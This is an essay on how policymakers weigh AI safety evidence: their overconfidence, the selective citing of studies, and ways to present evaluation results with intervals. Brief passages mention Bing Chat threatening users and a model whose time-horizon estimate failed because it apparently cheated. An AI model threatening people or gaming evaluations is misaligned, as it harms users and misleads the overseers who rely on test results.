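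The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. More than 70% said a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. In effect, they were predicting that governments would respond more readily to harm than to warnings. However, most of the questions were about the balance of power and regulation, not what AI models can do.

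Other surveys cover people closer to legislation but measure attitudes and policy preferences. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators. These preferences can't serve as priors, because two aides who both want federal rules may disagree widely about what a model can do.

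### How sure officials are

An official's stated probability is only useful as a prior if their confidence tracks how often they are right. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested this on 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgments on questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

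Friedman scored each official by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% did worse than 0.250. The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But 96% would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

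Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%, so each answer was about 5 points too high on average. Asking about AI escaping human control may inflate answers in the same way, so a careful researcher would ask half the respondents how likely AI is to escape control and the other half how likely it is to stay under control.

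The officials were giving quick answers to a questionnaire that didn't ask about AI, and how overconfident people look depends partly on how hard the questions are. An AI adviser who says 90% therefore won't necessarily be right 57% of the time. But the overconfidence appeared in all 19 groups of officials, among both soldiers and civilians, and was stronger for forecasts than for present facts. Officials who chose phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers were overconfident too.

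Vivalt and Coville's comparison takes each person's prior as given, so it can't detect one way that excess certainty affects updating. Someone whose prior is too narrow will give new evidence too little weight. If they also think the new study is more precise than it is, as participants in that experiment did, the two errors pull their estimate in opposite directions and may partly cancel. But both errors make the person too certain, so the next study will have even less effect on them.

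Friedman gave a random subset of officials a note explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident. These officials spent an average of two minutes reading it and scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't see it (lower is better). That is still worse than answering 50% every time, but few interventions take so little time, and a briefing on AI could open with the same note.

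### No experiment yet with AI safety evidence

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measured officials' beliefs before and after they saw AI safety evidence, though several studies come close. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment from late 2021 that sent US state legislators different kinds of material about AI. It recorded whether their offices clicked on links or signed up for a webinar, which measures interest rather than belief. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts readings on AI safety and then asked for their views again. Their concern rose slightly, but there was too little data to tell whether the readings had caused it. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), from the public relations consultancy Teneo, used a randomised comparison in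 its survey of the British public but polled 102 members of parliament without one.

Legislators do take part in experiments. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. *Learning about Learning* (Nellis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether research results changed the beliefs of people who work on development policy. Either design would work with the results of an AI evaluation as the evidence.

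### Why before-and-after reports prove little

Without experiments, people who brief officials on AI tend to rely on reports of changed minds. One of the better documented reports concerns a public audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then answered counterarguments from a moderator, Greg Kestin, for about 35 minutes before taking questions. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%.

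That figure makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer at all. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. People who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with 60% raising their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

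Kestin and Soares report a p-value below 0.001 for the increase. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a large imbalance between upward and downward moves, but this doesn't show what caused the increase. The paper acknowledges that some people may have felt a higher answer was expected of them after an hour with a speaker who argued for it. About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys. If the 40 who answered only the first survey had not changed their minds, the average rise would shrink from 6.4 points to 4.4. People who disliked the talk may also have been more likely to leave before the second survey.

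A comparison group would have helped with some of this. The organisers could have randomly assigned half of the people who wanted to attend to a later date, and surveyed everyone at the same two times. If the answers of those still waiting also rose by 3 points, because of the news or because the first survey had made them think, the event would account for only about half of the rise. Even then, nobody could say whether the audience had moved by the right amount, because Soares presented an argument rather than a test with a known detection rate, and both good reasoning and effective salesmanship would make participants more confident.

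ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on AI far more capable than humans. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that ControlAI gave in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person. By the end of that period, over 100 parliamentarians had supported a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that eleven members of parliament, including some of the signatories, sponsored an amendment on AI emergencies. A Labour member, Alex Sobel, later introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

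García Martínez's account shows that members of parliament and their staff were wrong when they first saw ControlAI's statement and said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". It is much weaker evidence that briefings changed what members believed, because García Martínez did not record what anyone thought before a meeting, and those who agreed to meet may have been worried already. Members may also sign because constituents press them or because a trusted colleague has signed. García Martínez describes both, and also mentions the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. All of these would have won ControlAI some supporters without any briefings, and nobody can tell how many.

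### How many officials a proper test needs

A randomised test would brief some officials and not others, then ask both groups for a probability. The number of people it needs in each group depends on how much individual answers vary (their standard deviation) and on the smallest shift worth detecting:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (shift)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the briefing has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. For a shift of 5 percentage points and a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 400 ÷ 25, or about 251 people in each group. The total of 502 officials is equivalent to more than three quarters of the membership of the House of Commons.

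A standard deviation of 20 may be too low for the most contested questions. The answers about loss of control that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues received probably had a standard deviation of around 30. But asking everyone before the briefing as well as after it reduces the number of people needed, because it removes differences that existed from the start. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.8 between people's earlier and later answers.

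| Standard deviation | Shift to detect | People per group, asked only afterwards | People per group, asked before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 5 points | 251 | 90 |
| 20 points | 10 points | 63 | 23 |
| 30 points | 5 points | 565 | 203 |
| 30 points | 10 points | 141 | 51 |

Recording priors is worth doing simply because it lets a small sample detect smaller shifts. With 102 members of parliament, the number Teneo reached, and a standard deviation of 20 points, a test that measured beliefs only after showing the evidence could reliably detect shifts of about 11 points or more. Measuring beliefs beforehand as well would lower that threshold to about 7 points.

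Organisers should draw lots after officials have agreed to attend. If they draw lots first and only a third of those invited turn up, a 5-point effect on the people who came shrinks to a 1.7-point difference between the full groups, and organisers need nine times as many people to detect it. Comparing only those who came with everyone in the other group would again bias the result, because people who accept an invitation to hear about AI risk are not typical.

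Training courses are probably the best place to find enough officials. Friedman recruited nearly 1,900 through four military colleges, which made the survey part of their teaching. In return, he gave each participant individual feedback. In most classes, more than 90% of students took part. A civil service college could run a similar survey using an AI evaluation. Legislators are harder to recruit, but their advisers and committee staff are more numerous.

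Comparing briefed officials with unbriefed ones would show whether a briefing changes beliefs, but a misleading briefing could easily change them too. To find out whether officials update soundly, the organisers should also vary the strength of the evidence, as Vivalt and Coville did. Half of the briefed officials could see a positive result from a test that detects a dangerous ability 60% of the time, and the other half a positive result from a test that detects it 20% of the time. With the prior and false-alarm rate used earlier, the first group should put the chance that the ability is present at about 57%, and the second at about 31%. If both groups ended up at 57%, the officials would have listened to the briefing but ignored the quality of the test. Negative results would work less well, because the correct answers for the two groups would be too close together to tell apart with a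 few hundred people.

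## Choosing which evidence to put before them

An official can update correctly on everything they read and still end up badly wrong if someone else chose what they read. Suppose three teams independently run the test from the earlier example, which detects a dangerous ability 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. One team gets a positive result and two get negative ones. An official who starts with a 10% estimate that the model has the ability should end at about 19% after seeing all three results. If an adviser passes on only the two negative results, the official will end at about 2%, and if the adviser passes on only the positive one, at about 57%. The official can correct for this selection only if they know how the adviser chose the results.

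A preference for confirming evidence can therefore do harm before anyone misreads a result, because it affects which evidence people look for, share and cite.

### Looking for evidence and passing it on

*The Politics of Evidence Selection* reports an experiment on which evidence politicians choose to read. Three weeks before Austria's 2024 parliamentary election, researchers e-mailed 1,822 candidates links to two briefings on the same immigration reform. One emphasised that benefit cuts reduce immigration, and the other that they increase poverty among immigrants. Candidates from the far-right Freedom Party disproportionately opened the briefing that suited their party, while centrist candidates split more evenly between the two. The clicks don't show why candidates chose a briefing, and some may have wanted material for a campaign debate. Immigration divides parties far more sharply than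 most questions about AI safety do, so the pattern may be weaker for AI.

People outside electoral politics also look for support for what they already plan to do. *Evaluating and Using Observational Evidence* mentions research in which health policymakers found systematic reviews useful only when the reviews were commissioned to support decisions already made. But people who want support for a view sometimes still change it. *Feasibility of a rapid response mechanism to meet policymakers' urgent needs* is a case study of a service that wrote evidence briefs for health policymakers in a low-income country. The policymakers often had an answer already and wanted the confidence to act on it, but some changed their answer or their plans after reading the brief.

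Evidence also passes through several people before it reaches a minister. In 2009, Alex Stevens, a British academic, joined a team of civil servants in a Whitehall department for six months to watch how they used evidence. He found them highly committed to using it (Stevens 2011, *Telling policy stories*), but he also describes how they filtered it to fit the goals of powerful people (Stevens 2013, *Be wary of policy-makers bearing evidence*). This is one observer's account of one team. Such filtering doesn't require dishonesty, because an adviser who knows what a minister wants to announce, and has room for three findings out of twenty, can easily choose the three that best support the announcement without misreporting any.

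### What the two US parties cite

Citations are public, so researchers can study selection in them on a much larger scale. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear left or right leaning. Only 5% to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides. Because many papers are cited in just one document, overlap would be low even if party made no difference, but the researchers calculated that it would still be 12% to 13%. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, the overlap was 31%, compared with an expected 59%.

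The parties work on different subjects, which explains part of the gap. But the gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, both about the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited papers on how the effects differ between groups of people, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on jobs. Of the 62 papers they cited, they had one in common. Each may have described its papers accurately, but a legislator who read only one document would have missed most of the evidence cited in the other.

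We can't tell from these figures whether the writers avoided unwelcome papers or read widely and cited only what helped. The parties also differ in how often they cite science and how much they trust scientists. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-controlled committees. In a survey of about 3,500 political professionals, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that scientists, who mostly vote Democratic, may study more of the questions that interest Democrats.

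Computer science is one of the most divided fields. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that both sides cited the same computer science papers at only 20% to 25% of the expected rate, compared with about half in economics. But the documents they studied predate ChatGPT, so they contain little about the safety of today's AI models.

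Papers that both sides cited were older, more influential among scientists and less likely to be preprints (papers released before peer review). That makes them a natural choice for a brief to a committee with members from both parties. This advice is hard to follow for AI, because even the papers that only one party's committees cited were about eight years old on average, and an AI evaluation can go out of date in months.

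It may be better to give a new result to both left- and right-leaning think tanks when it goes to the committee. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that think tanks are a dominant source of scientific expertise for government, and that Democratic majorities in the House were less likely to cite right-leaning ones. If only one side's think tanks pick up a result, it may never reach the other side's committee staff.

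### Who supplies evidence on AI rules

US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Companies could gain control over the result by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match or check, which researchers call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from 10 agencies. They first removed supplementary attachments, very short comments and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

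| Commenter | All citations, compared with businesses | Research articles, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of those sources were websites. They were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just over half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. A regulator who worries about self-citation should therefore check the record of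 each organisation, not only companies. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities, though this comes from only 117 citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the information regulators see. That conclusion is fair but narrow, because they counted citations, and a company that describes tests of its own model may cite nothing, since nobody else has the data. The national security experts who complained of having to take companies' claims on faith were worried about such information. The study also couldn't measure how much any comment influenced a regulator, and companies also make their case in other ways, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress.

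### How much proof to wait for

If companies hold most of the evidence about their models, a government that waits for strong evidence before acting may be letting those companies decide when it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument against people who want proof of harm before regulation. One of its examples is California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

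Casper and colleagues argue that the published evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms more than other harms. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years delaying regulation by saying that the science was not yet settled.

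The comparison with tobacco is the weakest part of this case. It shows that people have asked for more evidence in bad faith, but people also ask for it when a danger really is doubtful. The disclosure point is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If companies can publish only the results that suit them, waiting for more evidence won't make it more balanced.

Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance is a reason to adopt what they call process regulation, which governs how developers work. Examples include registering models, documenting risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do. They respond to the objection that paperwork is a burden by saying that the leading companies had already promised to do the most demanding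 parts. Some critics also fear that reporting rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were needed.

Much of the paper's criticism is aimed at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The best argument for this is that a rule based on a guess may target the wrong thing and be hard to repeal. Bommasani's group wanted governments to look at marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If AI adds little to the risk of biological weapons, controls on companies that sell biological materials might do more good than rules on AI, and would also stop people who don't use AI.

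Casper and colleagues replied that the article's recommendations were too vague to act on and that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group made a more specific case and included a statement of their company ties. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies tell the public more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action. They acknowledged that industries had misused calls for evidence to justify inaction.

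The two sides now agree on most of the rules that would produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers worldwide agree, also calls for more transparency and reporting from developers. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU already require some of this.

They still differ over how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model, but a single high standard for every risk makes little sense. A government that wants to be 95% sure of a danger before acting is treating an unnecessary restriction as 19 times as harmful as a missed danger. That could be reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. As in the earlier release example, a 1% chance of danger justifies a restriction only if missing the danger would be far more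 harmful than restricting the model needlessly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing group included Bommasani and Casper, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues explain that governments may entrench rules that don't work or do harm if they act early, but waiting may leave society exposed. They don't say which mistake is worse, and they make no policy recommendations. One reason they give for the thin evidence is that developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal test results to themselves. They also say the new reporting rules are too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

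This restraint and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations make the report a good starting point for briefing people who disagree. But it covers only evidence published before December 2025, so an adviser who relied on it alone would miss Mythos Preview and the hacking of Hugging Face.

### Selecting the evidence for a brief

Four steps can limit a writer's tendency to favor evidence that confirms their views. Nobody appears to have tested these steps on officials, so the case for them rests on reasoning, though interviews give some support for the second. The examples assume the writer is preparing a brief on whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology.

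1. **Fix the inclusion rule before looking at the results.** The rule might cover every study since 2025 that compares novices with and without AI, whatever it found. This would bring in both the computer-based study, with its large effect, and the laboratory trial, whose participants preferred YouTube. A writer who already knows the results can ask a colleague who doesn't to draft the rule. The brief should list any study that the writer left out despite the rule, and explain why.

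2. **Include the strongest contrary study.** "Strongest" should mean the best methods, not the most extreme result. If the brief concludes that AI helps novices a great deal, the laboratory trial belongs in it. The brief should also say how many studies point each way, so that one contrary study doesn't make the evidence look evenly divided. In *Translating evidence into policy*, an interview study in Nepal, policymakers said they distrusted researchers who hid results that went against their aims. This suggests that leaving out the contrary study could cost the writer credibility, but it doesn't show that including it improves anyone's beliefs.

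3. **Say who funded each source.** The brief should also say who ran the study, how much access they had to the model, and whether the developer could stop them from publishing bad news. Writers should mark their own organisation's work too, since self-citation was common among every kind of organisation that Tran and colleagues studied.

4. **State what would have counted against the conclusion.** For example: "We would have concluded that AI gives little practical help if novices with AI had done no better than those without it in the laboratory." The writer should decide this before seeing the results. If no plausible result would have changed the conclusion, the studies were not the reason for it, and the brief should give the real one.

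The writer carries out all four steps, because trying to make the reader more careful can backfire. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan asked politicians to justify their evaluations of policy information, and the politicians relied more on their existing attitudes as a result. In the Austrian experiment, some candidates who could choose between two briefings opened the one they liked, which suggests putting the contrary study in the same document as the main finding, preferably on the first page.

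## Showing how certain and how large a result is

A brief that includes the right studies can still mislead readers who can't tell which results are precise and which are large enough to matter. In experiments, officials had trouble judging both, but the layout of a result could help them.

### The cost of variance neglect

In the invented example used earlier, an official expects an AI model to add 5 percentage points to a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task, and a study finds that it adds 20. The official should raise the estimate to 12.5 if the study is precise and to 6.5 if it is imprecise. An official who gives every study a weight of 0.3 will raise it to 9.5 in both cases, which is 3 points too low for the precise study and 3 too high for the imprecise one.

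Those two errors cancel out on average, so checking whether this reader usually updates too much or too little would not reveal variance neglect. Vivalt and Coville therefore compare the weights a reader gives the two studies. The correct weight falls from 0.5 for the precise study to 0.1 for the imprecise one, so a reader whose weight falls only from 0.35 to 0.25 is neglecting variance.

Vivalt and Coville point out that small pilot programmes often show larger and less certain effects than the same programmes do at full scale. Officials who give a few pilots too much weight may become so sure of their views that they hardly change them when a large study comes out. The same could easily happen with evidence about a new AI danger, if a handful of attempts on one model come first and a proper study comes much later.

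Misreading intervals can also distort spending. Vivalt and Coville estimate that participants who saw wide intervals in the real-money task would have cut cash transfers by 14.5 percentage points instead of 8.4 if they had read the intervals correctly, but the researchers warn against relying on the exact figure.

### Intervals or sample sizes

People might neglect precision because they misunderstand confidence intervals or because they overlook them. To find out which, Vivalt and Coville ran a separate experiment with 877 online workers. Participants first stated their beliefs about a programme's effect, then said how many of their 100 tokens they would pay to see another study's result before guessing again. A guess close enough to the truth won a bonus, and unspent tokens were worth a little money, so participants had a reason to bid what the information was worth to them.

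Each participant bid on results at seven levels of precision. Each offer described the precision as a 95% confidence interval, the equivalent 99% interval or a sample size. The table shows the average bids for three of these levels, next to what a Bayesian with the same prior beliefs would have paid.

| Precision of the result | Bayesian | 95% interval | 99% interval | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
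| Highest (95% interval 5.3 points wide) | 39.8 tokens | 22.4 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| Middle (9.8 points wide) | 12.4 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Lowest (14.3 points wide) | 4.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 14.6 |

A Bayesian would have paid 35 tokens more for the most precise result than for the least precise one. Participants paid only 5 tokens more when they saw 95% intervals, and 11 more when they saw sample sizes. Showing sample sizes instead of 95% intervals more than doubled people's response to precision, but that response was still only about a third as large as a Bayesian's.

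The bids for 99% intervals suggest that misunderstanding is part of the problem. For the same study, a 99% interval is wider than a 95% interval because it has to contain the true value more often, but it holds no extra information. Participants still bid more for the 99% version at every level of precision, perhaps because they took "99%" as a mark of quality. Vivalt and Coville suggest that unconventional intervals might encourage better updating, but these bids give little support for using 99% intervals. The 99% intervals raised bids by similar amounts for precise and imprecise studies, which moved bids for imprecise studies further from what a Bayesian would bid.

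The participants were online workers, not officials, and 90% of those who tried the task failed the attention checks. The results therefore come from an unusually careful minority, who still made large mistakes. The bids also measure how much people valued information before seeing it, which is not quite the same as how much it would have changed their views. An earlier version of the experiment in 2016, without the sample sizes, gave nearly the same results.

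The finding is still a good reason to print the number of people or tasks next to the interval. In AI evaluations, the writer has to choose that number carefully. The 520 templated requests in the earlier example gave only about as much information as 150 independent ones, so printing "520" would make the test look more precise than it was.

### Weak signals and strong ones

People show the same tendency when the evidence is a yes-or-no signal instead of an estimate with an interval. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) proposes that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far, so they move them a moderate amount. This is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. The paper reports this pattern in abstract laboratory tasks, a more realistic experiment, sports betting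 and financial markets.

An official who reads about AI tests in this way might treat every positive result as if a dangerous model were four times as likely as a safe one to produce it. If the official initially saw a 10% chance that a model was dangerous, any single positive result would raise that to 31%.

| Likelihood ratio of the positive result | Correct belief, starting from 10% | Belief of someone who always uses 4 |
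|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (very weak test) | 13% | 31% |
| 4 | 31% | 31% |
| 12 (good test) | 57% | 31% |

This helps explain why the same official can seem alarmist one month and complacent the next. It also means that general advice to "take the evidence more seriously" or "be more sceptical" will correct one error by making the other worse. A brief could instead print the middle column for the relevant test, with rows for a few starting beliefs, so that readers don't have to work out how far to move their own.

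### Making size easier to judge

Officials also respond too little to how much good or harm something does. In *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact*, Toma and Bell (2023) asked US government officials to put a value on public programmes with different impacts. When a programme's impact doubled, the officials' valuation rose by only 33%, and that of members of the public by only 21%.

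Toma and Bell then tested two decision aids, which are standard ways of presenting results to make them easier to compare or judge. One showed two programmes side by side instead of one at a time. The other converted a programme's total cost into a cost per person per year. For example, a programme that costs $10 million and helps 5,000 people for two years costs $1,000 per person per year. One that costs $12 million and helps 10,000 people for three years costs $400 per person per year, even though its total cost is higher.

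With the aids, doubling the impact raised the officials' valuation by about 53% and the public's by about 42%. Some of the remaining shortfall from 100% may be reasonable, because an official who doubts a large claimed benefit should discount it. But officials could have calculated a cost per person per year themselves, so an improvement from such an aid suggests that they had found the comparison difficult, not just that they distrusted the claims.

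Side-by-side comparison is easy to apply to AI. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in AISI's simulated attack, a figure that means more to an official alongside the next best model's 16. Almost any new model looks impressive next to one from two years ago, so the fairest comparison is usually with the best earlier model that the same testers ran under the same conditions.

A single unit is harder to find for AI risks, which have no budget or number of people helped. For hacking, one candidate is the cost per successful attack. Suppose each attempt on AISI's simulated network cost $100. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so each success would cost about $333. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, so each would cost about $167. An official can compare those figures with what a criminal might gain from a break-in.

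But a single figure hides uncertainty. With ten attempts, the 95% interval for the first version's success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the cost per success could be from about $150 to $1,500. A brief that gave the cost per success without this interval would make the size clear but encourage the variance neglect described above.

### How a time horizon loses its interval

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, publishes the best-known attempt to measure AI ability in a unit that anyone can understand. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The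 task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon".

In May 2026, METR published an estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports it as 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, or about one to seven working days.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Two days later, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article gave no interval for that figure and didn't say how often the models succeeded. If an estimate of 40 hours had the same proportional uncertainty as the estimate for Mythos Preview, its interval would run from about 21 hours to 138, or from half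 a working week to more than three weeks. The update used a new set of tasks, so its uncertainty may be different, but readers couldn't tell from the headline that there was any.

Faisal did relay two other cautions, that most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates and that few of its tasks call for judgment. The shortage of judgment tasks matters because models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

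METR's own explanation of the measure, written before the November update, warns against several natural misreadings:

- The horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.
- The people who set the task lengths were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't cover 8 hours of an experienced employee's work.
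- The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.
- A 50% horizon doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.
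- Estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut would bring 16 hours down to about 10. Officials also need to ask which success rate matters for their decision. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can easily try again, but not for a hospital that wants to automate its records.

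Officials who hear that AI time horizons double every few months should also know that each doubling can represent a different amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

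Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter. Faisal reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment by Naam, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But OpenAI itself reported that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Officials therefore need to know what kind of task a figure like "sixteen hours" refers to before they can use it.

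### One result as a short table

A brief could present the estimate for Mythos Preview like this. The figures for the earlier model come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

| | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
|---|---|
| Result | 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks |
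| 95% interval | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| Number of tasks | 228, of which only 5 take a person 16 hours or more |
| Human baseline | Skilled professionals who were new to the task; times for the longest tasks are more often estimates |
| Previous model | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66) |

The row on tasks matters most. "228 tasks" sounds like a large test, but METR had only five tasks at the length where the estimate falls. Vivalt and Coville's result on sample sizes suggests that readers who skip the interval may still understand "only 5".

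In the last row, the interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, but the newer model, Mythos Preview, could still be better. METR gave both models largely the same tasks. If those tasks happened to suit AI unusually well, both estimates would be too high, and the difference between them could still be real. Testers who publish comparisons should calculate an interval for the difference itself, which would settle whether the newer model is better.

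The interval affects how sure an official should be more than it affects their best guess. Suppose an adviser expected a horizon of 8 hours and was about two-thirds sure that it lay between 4 and 16. Because horizons grow by multiplication, it makes sense to apply the formula for the updating weight to doublings instead of hours. The weight is then about 0.68, so a result taken as 16 hours should move the adviser's estimate to roughly 13. Someone who ignored the interval would adopt the headline figure of 16, which is not far off. But the adviser's 95% range should still run from about 6 to 28 hours, so a plan that works only if the horizon is close to 16 would be a poor one.

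Sometimes the accurate entry in the first row is "no reliable figure." Metavert reports, under the heading of cheating, that METR could not produce a robust estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A writer who leaves such a model out of a comparison because it has no number hides something an official would want to know.

### Evaluation Cards

A table written by hand depends on the testers publishing what belongs in it, and they often don't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a standard record for AI test results and introduces a website that fills it in automatically from public sources. For each result, the card shows which settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how completely the benchmark is documented, and whether the developer or an outsider reported the score. It also flags differences in set-up that make two scores hard to compare. Readers can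 choose between a research view and a policy view.

The card also shows what the testers measured to get each score. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH, a well-known mathematics benchmark, refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. An official who saw only the claim could easily compare that score with another model's score on a different part.

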